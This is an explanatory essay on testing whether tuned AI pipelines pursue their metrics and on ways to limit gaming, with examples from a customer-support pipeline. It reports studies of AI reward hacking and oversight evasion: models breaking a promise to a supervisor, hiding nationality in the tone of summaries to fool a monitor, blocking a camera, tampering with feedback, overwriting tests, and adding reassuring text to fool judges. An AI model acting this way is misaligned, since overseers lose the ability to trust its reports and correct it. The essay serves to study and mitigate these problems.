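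With trained weights, no such sentence is needed. The persuasion models kept using manipulative strategies despite written guidance. But training was still running, as in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, and could have produced those strategies by itself.

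## Testing whether a tuned composite pursues its metric

To find out whether a tuned system pursues its metric by itself, engineers have to switch the tuner off, change the situation and see what the system does. Two published measures help in designing such a test.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define "maximum entropy goal-directedness" as how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it acts at random.

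A system can pursue a goal and still make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of competence. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility. For a single choice in situation s, this gives action a the probability

$$p_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(s,b)}}$$

where u is the expected utility of an action and β sets how reliably the system picks the better one. With k possible actions, the measure is

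$$G = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln\frac{1}{k}\right]$$

One finds the β that best predicts the system's actual choices, takes the average log-probability it gives those choices, and subtracts the average log-probability that random guessing would give them.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has ln ½ = −0.69, so G is 0.19 nats. G reaches 0.69, the maximum for two actions, whether the mouse always finds the cheese or always avoids it, because the cheese's position predicts the mouse's behaviour equally well in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give G a negative sign when the mouse avoids the cheese.

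Suppose the support pipeline's drafter ends each reply with either variant B's form or an apology. The form keeps more tickets closed when the message has no "reopen" button, and the apology keeps more closed, by the same margin, when the message has one.

| Drafter | G, tickets without the button | G, even mix of tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends the form | 0.69 | 0 |
| Picks the better ending 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |

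On the tickets used in tuning, the drafter with one fixed trick looks more goal-directed than the one that adapts. Once half the tickets have the button, the adaptive drafter looks more goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only situations where one observes the system, and suggest that intervening on the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones.

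The measure also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a small grid world, widening the target from one square to three lowered G for the best policy from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies did well. A support metric that most replies satisfy would likewise provide little evidence of a goal.

Researchers must also choose the outcome carefully. A fixed rule looks perfectly goal-directed when the outcome is its own output, so measuring a drafter against the text it writes would be useless.

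### How fully a model uses its abilities

If a pipeline fails to find a new route, it may not be pursuing the outcome, or it may lack the ability to find one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by comparing a model's result with what its abilities should allow:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

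They estimate R_able by testing the skills separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error. They first ask the model only to estimate one block's height, and they record how far off it is. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured that accurately in the full task. If towers from random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers averaged 17 cm and the model's actual towers averaged 16.5 cm, GD would be 0.75.

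In the spring of 2025, they tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on this task and three others. Most models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what it was able to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a property of the model and not just the task.

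In a further test, which resembles blocking a route, the model has to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower falls down at a preset height, and the model can then rebuild it or give up. Models with higher GD generally rebuilt more, except for the Gemini models. But rebuilding only repeats the old method, so the test measures persistence more than the ability to find another way.

These models are now old, and all of them had the goal in their instructions, so the experiment is more useful here as a method than as evidence about tuned systems.

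### Freezing the pipeline and blocking its route

A test of the support pipeline could go like this:

1. Switch off the tuner and fix every weight, prompt and line of code. If the pipeline keeps notes from one ticket to the next, leave them on, because they are part of it.
2. Measure the score on new tickets, since luck may have inflated the score from tuning.
3. Add the "reopen" button and measure the score in the first week.
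4. Measure it again in the fourth week.
5. Do the same with an untuned pipeline made of the same services.

The four services don't observe reopened tickets, so suppose the company gives both pipelines notes on which replies led to them. These are invented results:

| Pipeline | Before the button | First week with it | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Variant B | 78% | 70% | 70% |
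| Drafter trained on the score | 78% | 71% | 76% |

Let T be the tuned pipeline's score and U the untuned one's, with subscripts for the week. The recovery due to tuning is

$$(T_4 - T_1) - (U_4 - U_1)$$

This difference is zero for variant B and five points for the trained drafter. Detecting a five-point difference between four groups takes about 2,700 tickets per group, twice as many per group as comparing two groups.

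One recovery in the score doesn't establish a goal, because the drafter may have learned two fixed tricks, such as the form and an apology, and switched to the second when the first was blocked. The company could block the apology as well and see whether a third tactic appears. It should also phone customers to check whether the score recovered because the pipeline is solving more problems.

If the score doesn't recover, the approach of Everitt and colleagues can help explain why. The company could tell a copy of the untuned pipeline to keep tickets closed by any means, and test it on simulated customers so that no real ones are mistreated. If that copy reaches 76% with the button in place and the tuned pipeline stays at 70%, the services were capable of finding another route, but tuning had not led them to search for one.

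### When the base model finds the new route

A capable drafter might adapt without any tuning. It could read in its notes that customers keep reopening tickets, infer that this is bad, and try something else. If the untuned pipeline rises from 70% to 75% over the same four weeks in which the tuned one rises from 71% to 76%, none of the recovery is due to tuning.

Anyone who tested only the tuned pipeline would see it lose its gain and then recover most of it, and would probably conclude, wrongly, that tuning had given it a goal. The pipeline might still harm customers, but the company would have to look for the cause in the base model or in the notes it had added.

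A sentence that the tuner added to the prompt, such as "keep the ticket closed", could have a similar effect. The company could delete it and repeat the test, much as Biddulph and Carroll deleted gaming instructions from GEPA's prompts. If the recovery disappears, the goal was in that sentence. Ordinary retry code can also look like a search for new routes, so the untuned pipeline needs the same retries unless the tuner added them. Retries that the tuner added are part of what tuning did.

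### Changing what the metric rewards

A drafter could find a new tactic because it has learned to keep customers quiet or because it has learned to raise the score, whatever the score measures. Blocking the form doesn't show which of these it has learned.

Psychologists use a related test called outcome devaluation, in which they train an action with a reward and then make the reward worthless. An action chosen for its outcome stops, while a habit continues. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes this test and proposes running it on a language-model agent, either by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless or by setting the reward to zero without telling it.

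The support company could go further and reverse the metric, counting reopened tickets as successes during a trial in which it wants to hear about every remaining fault.

| What the drafter has learned | After the button | After the metric is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| To send the form | Keeps sending the form | Keeps sending the form |
| To keep customers quiet | Tries another tactic | Still keeps customers quiet |
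| To raise the score | Tries another tactic | Encourages customers to write back |

Information about the reversal can reach the frozen pipeline only through its prompt or its notes. A capable model may follow a new instruction simply because it is there, so the untuned pipeline should receive the same notice.

Even then, each test can rule out some candidate goals, but more than one will remain. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell a goal from a more specific version of it. For example, "keep customers quiet" and "keep customers quiet without lying" predict the same behaviour except when lying would help.

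Looking inside the model may narrow them down. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model moving towards a goal in a grid world. The researchers could decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal from its internal activity, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. Engineers with access to a drafter's weights could similarly check whether it represents a customer's chance of writing back.

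### Testing each service alone

If the trained drafter recovers just as well when the other three services are untuned, the drafter is enough to explain the result. Showing that the composite has a goal its parts lack would require the tuned services to recover together when none of them does so alone.

That is possible in principle. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as one agent if doing so correctly predicts how its joint behaviour changes under interventions. They prove that this works for the actor and critic that Kenton and colleagues discussed. A single agent that maximized the reward would make the same choices as the pair, although neither member maximizes it.

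They also simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels, changed the citizens' preferences, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming no change, this lowered the error by 95% when each country chose the level with the highest total utility for its citizens, and by 89% with median voting. It raised the error by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. Whether a group behaves like one agent can therefore depend on how its members' choices are combined, and in a composite the connecting code combines them.

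Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent in any non-trivial sense if each member follows a rule that stays the same whatever changes elsewhere. A frozen pipeline without memory seems to fit this description.

### Which results would favour each view

If the composite has become an optimizer, the tuned pipeline should recover after the button appears, and the untuned one should not. The recovery should also be greater with more tuning and continue as the company blocks further routes. The most direct evidence would be a recovery that needs several tuned services, because no single component could then explain it.

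Drexler's view predicts no such recovery if the objective was bounded and penalized side effects. A negative result would also fit his view. Suppose the untuned pipeline rises from 70% to 75% and the tuned one only from 70% to 71%, so the formula gives −4. Tuning would then have removed a general ability that the task didn't need, as Drexler expects.

Both Drexler's view and the tuning-loop view predict no recovery while the tuner is off, so telling them apart requires another test. The company could add a penalty for discouraged customers to the metric and restart the tuner. If the tuner then found new ways to discourage customers without incurring the penalty, that would favour the tuning-loop view, whereas settling on solving more problems would favour Drexler's.

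### The nearest evidence

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this comparison on a tuned composite. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls for evaluations of dangerous emergent behaviour in groups of AI systems and warns that methods for understanding one agent's goals may not carry over easily to a group's.

Researchers have tested groups of language models for collective behaviour, but without outcome tuning. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups play a guessing game. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that each group had ten agents, which could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the group's guess was too high or too low. Riedl used information theory to measure whether the agents together carried information that they did not carry separately. Giving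 each agent a persona produced stable differences between them, and telling them to think about the other agents made the group's behaviour more stable. Prompts can therefore change how integrated a group is, but this doesn't show whether the group would find a new way to improve a metric.

The best evidence on changing the metric comes from single models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other said the reverse. Neither set described how models behave.

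In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then decide whether to break the promise to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour followed its beliefs about the grader much more closely, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. This supports the first view for components whose weights the tuner trains, since the model changed its behaviour without receiving any new reward. However, the copies were not strictly frozen, because the researchers changed their beliefs through further training. o3 had also trained on a huge range of graded tasks, which would encourage learning about graders in general more than a drafter's training on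 support tickets would.

Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognize a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. If a support pipeline's prompt states that the metric has been reversed, the test could produce a false negative in the same way.

Their experiments also show how much a base model can contribute to a false positive. They compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that had been trained to cheat on tests. They measured how far each shifted towards the grader's preferred way of writing a Python list when other documents said that users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law preferred the alternative. The cheating version shifted by 86 percentage points on average, but the unmodified model shifted by 33, so it would have been wrong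 to attribute all 86 points to the training.

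## Ways to limit outer optimization, and what they cost

A company can limit its tuner without knowing whether its pipeline as a whole optimizes for the metric. It can change what the tuner scores, make the tuner search less, or withhold the score from some components. Each limit reduces the gain from tuning and still leaves some kinds of gaming possible.

### Changing what the tuner scores

A shorter window makes the tuner less likely to favour slow effects. If it measured new customers for only one day, it would reject the setup guide, which loses a point on the first day but gains more later. Reassigning customers between variants every day, as in context swapping, has a similar effect. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues found in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that overoptimization did less damage in simulated decision problems when agents gave later rewards less weight.

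But a short window also makes a customer's silence a less reliable sign that the problem was solved. Suppose half of the 300 customers with unsolved problems take more than a day to write back. The original pipeline then scores 85% on a one-day window, although it solves only 70% of problems.

Drexler's conditions add penalties for resource use and side effects, but these work only for effects that somebody measures. To count the customers who give up, the support company could phone a sample of customers and ask whether their problems were solved. If it then rejected only variants that lower the share of solved problems, variant B would pass, because it solves the same 700 as the original. Requiring the share to rise would reject B. Telling a 75% share from a 70% share takes 1,344 calls per arm, so a year of weekly two-arm tests would take about 140,000 calls.

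Adding a measure to the tuning objective doesn't guarantee that tuning will preserve it. Meta rewarded its chatbot for helpfulness as well as for predicted hearts, and helpfulness still fell.

### Searching less

The simplest limit is to try fewer prompts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 prompts averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 averages 1.77, so the smaller search gives up 45% of the apparent gain. A small search protects well against rare tricks but poorly against common ones. If one prompt in 20 discourages complaints, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one. A proposer that reads failed conversations may find such a prompt in even fewer attempts.

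Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule for stopping a search before it does harm. They describe an agent by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies define a point in a space with flat walls, and the metric and the true goal are two directions in that space, separated by an angle θ. Training first moves the point straight in the metric's direction, which also improves performance on the true goal if θ is less than 90°. When the point reaches a wall, training moves it along the wall in whatever direction still raises the metric, and that direction may lead away from the goal.

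Let φ be the angle between the current direction of travel and the metric. The goal could be up to θ further away, so it might start to suffer once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when

$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$$

The left side is the metric's rise per unit of movement, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Training should stop when this fraction falls below sin θ.

For example, with θ at 30°, training stops when the metric rises at less than half the maximum rate. At φ = 70° the rate is 0.34 of the maximum, so training has stopped. Continuing would lower the goal by 0.17 per unit if the goal is on the far side of the metric, 100° from the direction of travel, but would raise it by 0.77 if the goal is on the near side, 40° away. Stopping therefore rules out the smaller loss at the risk of missing the larger gain.

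The researchers tested this on small simulated problems, such as grid worlds, where they knew both the metric and the goal. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With the rule, it never fell, but the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem.

A company would have to estimate θ. If the estimate is too high, the company stops too soon, and if it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The rule also suits gradual training better than prompt search, where a single edit can produce variant B's complete form.

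### Protecting the evaluation set

A company can also limit how much information the tuner gets from each score. The Ladder, an algorithm designed for machine-learning competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Thresholdout compares the score on a working set with the score on a protected set. If the two are close, it returns only the working score. Otherwise, it returns the protected score with random noise added.

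In the earlier example, a system stores answers to 200 yes-or-no questions and improves by flipping one answer at a time, which changes the score by half a point. If the Ladder reports only improvements of more than two points, single flips give the tuner no information, and the score stays near 50%. A tuner that flips 25 answers at once would still beat the margin by luck about one time in five, so the rule slows this kind of overfitting but doesn't stop it.

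The drawback is that small real improvements also go unreported, and a large product may depend on them. Neither algorithm would help against variant B, because the fault there is in the metric.

### Choosing at random from the best designs

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks designs from a trusted distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring design.

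Its guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing which designs are harmful. Let D(x) be the probability of design x under the trusted distribution, Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(x) the harm it does, which is never negative. Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of the designs that remain by at most 1/q, so

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x D(x)\,h(x)$$

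If one trusted design in 10,000 is harmful and q is 0.01, the chance of choosing a harmful one is at most 1%. It reaches 1% only if every harmful design scores in the top hundredth, and then a tuner that always takes the top score might choose a harmful design every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, says that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

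The table shows how the bound changes with q for the same distribution, with normally distributed scores:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 100% |

Each step down the table brings a smaller improvement and ten times the risk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that someone can keep lowering q and see performance improve until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

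The guarantee covers a planner as well as a simple trick. If one ordinary design in a million contains a component that looks for new ways to silence customers, at most one in 10,000 designs chosen with q = 0.01 will contain one. But at this setting, the bound gives no protection against a trick that appears in one prompt in 20.

Repeated rounds also weaken the protection that quantilizing gives. If a tuner quantilizes with q = 0.01, generates variations on the result and quantilizes again, some designs can become 10,000 times as likely as before, so a harm that had a one-in-10,000 chance could become certain. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

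*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee requires a limit on how far the metric can underrate a design. Without that limit, a quantilizer might pass over designs that are much better than their scores suggest, and only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers that imitated the best human demonstrations in three simulated games. Agents trained only to maximize the score gamed it in all three, and the quantilizers did better. But quantilization substantially outperformed imitating all the demonstrations in only one game, where a simulated robot had to hop forward, and only with q = 0.01. It did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations, so they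 only approximated the method in the proof.

Other kinds of randomness are not a substitute for quantilizing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a bound for a quantilizing agent and shows that two common ways of randomizing an agent's choices don't achieve the same bound.

### Where a trusted distribution of pipelines would come from

Engineers' past designs are one possible source, but there are few of them. The Dropbox team made five manual prompt changes in a month. At that rate, collecting 100 designs would take 20 months, and the top 1% of those would be a single prompt.

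A language model can easily write thousands of designs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using one as the base distribution and asking it what a good and extremely capable person would do. The simplest version takes several samples and returns the best. With 100 samples, the chance that any contains a one-in-10,000 harm is about 1%, nearly the same as the bound for q = 0.01. With one sample, the result is no more capable than an ordinary good person.

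The company would still have to establish that harmful designs are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to inspect about 30,000 designs and find none harmful. They would also have to recognize harmful designs, and variant B's form looks harmless.

The model should not know how the tuner will score its designs. Most of the agents in *BAITBENCH* took shortcuts when they knew the score they had to raise, so designs from such agents are hard to trust. Hiding the scoring from the model rules out the written feedback that makes GEPA and Meta-Harness efficient. Training a system to quantilize is harder still than sampling and ranking finished designs, and a comment on Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

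### Keeping the outcome away from some components

Freezing a component's weights prevents it from learning from the score. In experiments by Ziems and colleagues, this scored an average of 3.4 points lower than tuning the prompts and then the weights. With frozen weights, engineers can read what tuning added and delete any instructions that game the metric. Fixed interfaces add some protection by withholding information, as Drexler argued, but the tuner can still write a trick into a frozen component's prompt.

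If developers do train the components, they can reward each step for its quality as well as for the final result. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. A component then learns actions that look good and raise the final score, including tricks that the step's rater can't detect.

Their method, MONA, removes that path by training each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In the support pipeline, a classifier trained this way would get its reward from a reviewer's opinion of the topic label. Training would then not push "billing" toward meaning "likely to give up", even if the drafter used the label that way.

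In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

Under both methods the model learned to avoid the monitor's penalties, but with ordinary training it also learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one, then used the tone to decide. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The same change did not affect the MONA model, which scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

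In another test, an agent in a grid world earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned further ahead used one block to obstruct the camera's view and then pushed in both. Agents trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended. MONA could work even when the approval was quite inaccurate, although the researchers then had to let the agent plan a few steps ahead.

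The source of the approval matters more. When the researchers had a frozen model finish the task and judged each loan summary by the score of that model's decision, the hidden signals came back.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming experiment described earlier, the model could still write code that returned the tests' expected answers. If the support drafter's immediate reward is a closed ticket, it could still learn variant B's form under MONA.

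There is little evidence on separate agents. The researchers also built a series of auctions where two bidders could gain by colluding, to test whether MONA would prevent collusion. The bidders tried colluding under ordinary training but didn't keep it up, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA helps.

### Rating a reply that the customer never sees

Even a reviewer's approval can be a misleading training signal if a component can influence the rating. Suppose some of the drafter's replies ask the customer to post a thank-you message, and seeing one makes the reviewer add 5 points to whatever reply they are rating on that ticket. On its merits, an ordinary reply deserves 1 point and a reply that asks for thanks deserves 0. Ordinary training would favor asking for thanks, because it earns 5 points while an ordinary reply earns 1.

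*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action from the rating. The drafter would write two replies independently. The company would send one and have the reviewer rate the other, and training would use only the rated reply. If the drafter asks for thanks half the time, the thank-you adds an average of 2.5 points to the ratings of both kinds of reply. The ordinary reply then averages 3.5 and the one asking for thanks averages 2.5, so training favours the better reply.

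In general, let k be the rated reply, δ(k) its true rating, c the distortion caused by the reply that was sent, and π(k) the probability that the drafter writes k. The average training update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to 1, so the distortion cancels out on average even if the reviewer never notices it.

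Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game where agents collected apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The first four agents below could tamper with their feedback in this way during training, and the last could not:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
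| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing later rewards with approval, and decoupling removed most of the tampering that remained. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with less accurate human judgement.

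The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. A reply that itself flatters or misleads the reviewer still receives extra credit.

### Penalizing what a monitor detects

The tampering detector had worked well on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

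Language models can learn to evade monitors too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming tasks where it could overwrite the tests, and penalized it when a monitor detected that it had. Some monitors were language models that judged the answer, and others were probes, small classifiers run on the model's internal activity. In most runs with a basic version of either monitor, the model still learned to overwrite the tests.

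A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. The researchers also simulated monitors whose mistakes were random, and one that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random mistakes give a model no pattern to exploit, but a real judge makes predictable ones, and the model learned to exploit them with tricks such as adding reassuring explanations after its code. These tricks also fooled three other judges that the model had never trained against, so a company can't assume that a second judge kept in reserve will catch what the first one misses.

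Stronger penalties suppressed gaming more often but also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. Dropping suspicious examples from training instead of penalizing them kept the model's internal activity from changing in ways that fooled a probe, but the model could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. Easier tasks also helped, presumably because honest work earned more reward.

A medical chatbot had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses. Combining these lessons made it do so only about as often as a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. In biography writing, an improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts to add detail, but an improved probe barely helped. Wong and colleagues used one small model and loopholes they already knew about, so their results may not carry over to larger systems with unknown loopholes.

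### Who would accept the lost performance

| Limit | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short window | Loses changes with delayed benefits | Tricks that work quickly |
| Charges and second measures | Extra measurement, such as 2,700 calls per test | Side effects that nobody measures |
| Small search | 45% of the apparent gain, for 16 candidates instead of 1,000 | Common tricks and skilled proposers |
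| Early stopping | 10% to 44% of the reward in simulations | A metric further from the goal than expected |
| Protected evaluation set | Misses small improvements | A bad metric |
| Quantilization | The highest-scoring designs, and proposals based on feedback | Common harms and repeated rounds |
| Frozen weights | 3.4 points in one set of experiments | Tricks in prompts and code |
| MONA | Good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand | Tricks that take one step |
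| Decoupled approval | A separate rating for an unsent reply | Replies that mislead the rater |
| Monitors | Varies, from almost nothing to much of the gain from training | Evasion |

Whether a limit worsens results depends partly on which number one looks at. In the apple game, decoupled approval earned 7% less than training with secure feedback, but almost 14 times as much as ordinary training, where the agent could tamper with the feedback. In the programming task, MONA lowered only the measured score.

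In the loan task, avoiding the use of nationality lowered measured accuracy by up to 30 points. A lender barred from using nationality would have to accept that loss anyway. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where developers can probably still detect and fix gaming. They suggest more monitoring first, and developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. Karwowski and colleagues similarly recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding overoptimization is essential.

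A support vendor has less reason to accept a limit if its clients pay per closed ticket. At Intercom's price of $0.99 per resolution, and if every closed ticket counts as a resolution, variant B earns $772.20 per 1,000 tickets and variant A earns $742.50. A limit that leads the vendor to choose A costs it $29.70, while its client gets 50 more problems solved. If clients paid the same price only for problems that customers confirmed were solved, A would earn $49.50 more than B, though somebody would have to pay for the confirmation calls.
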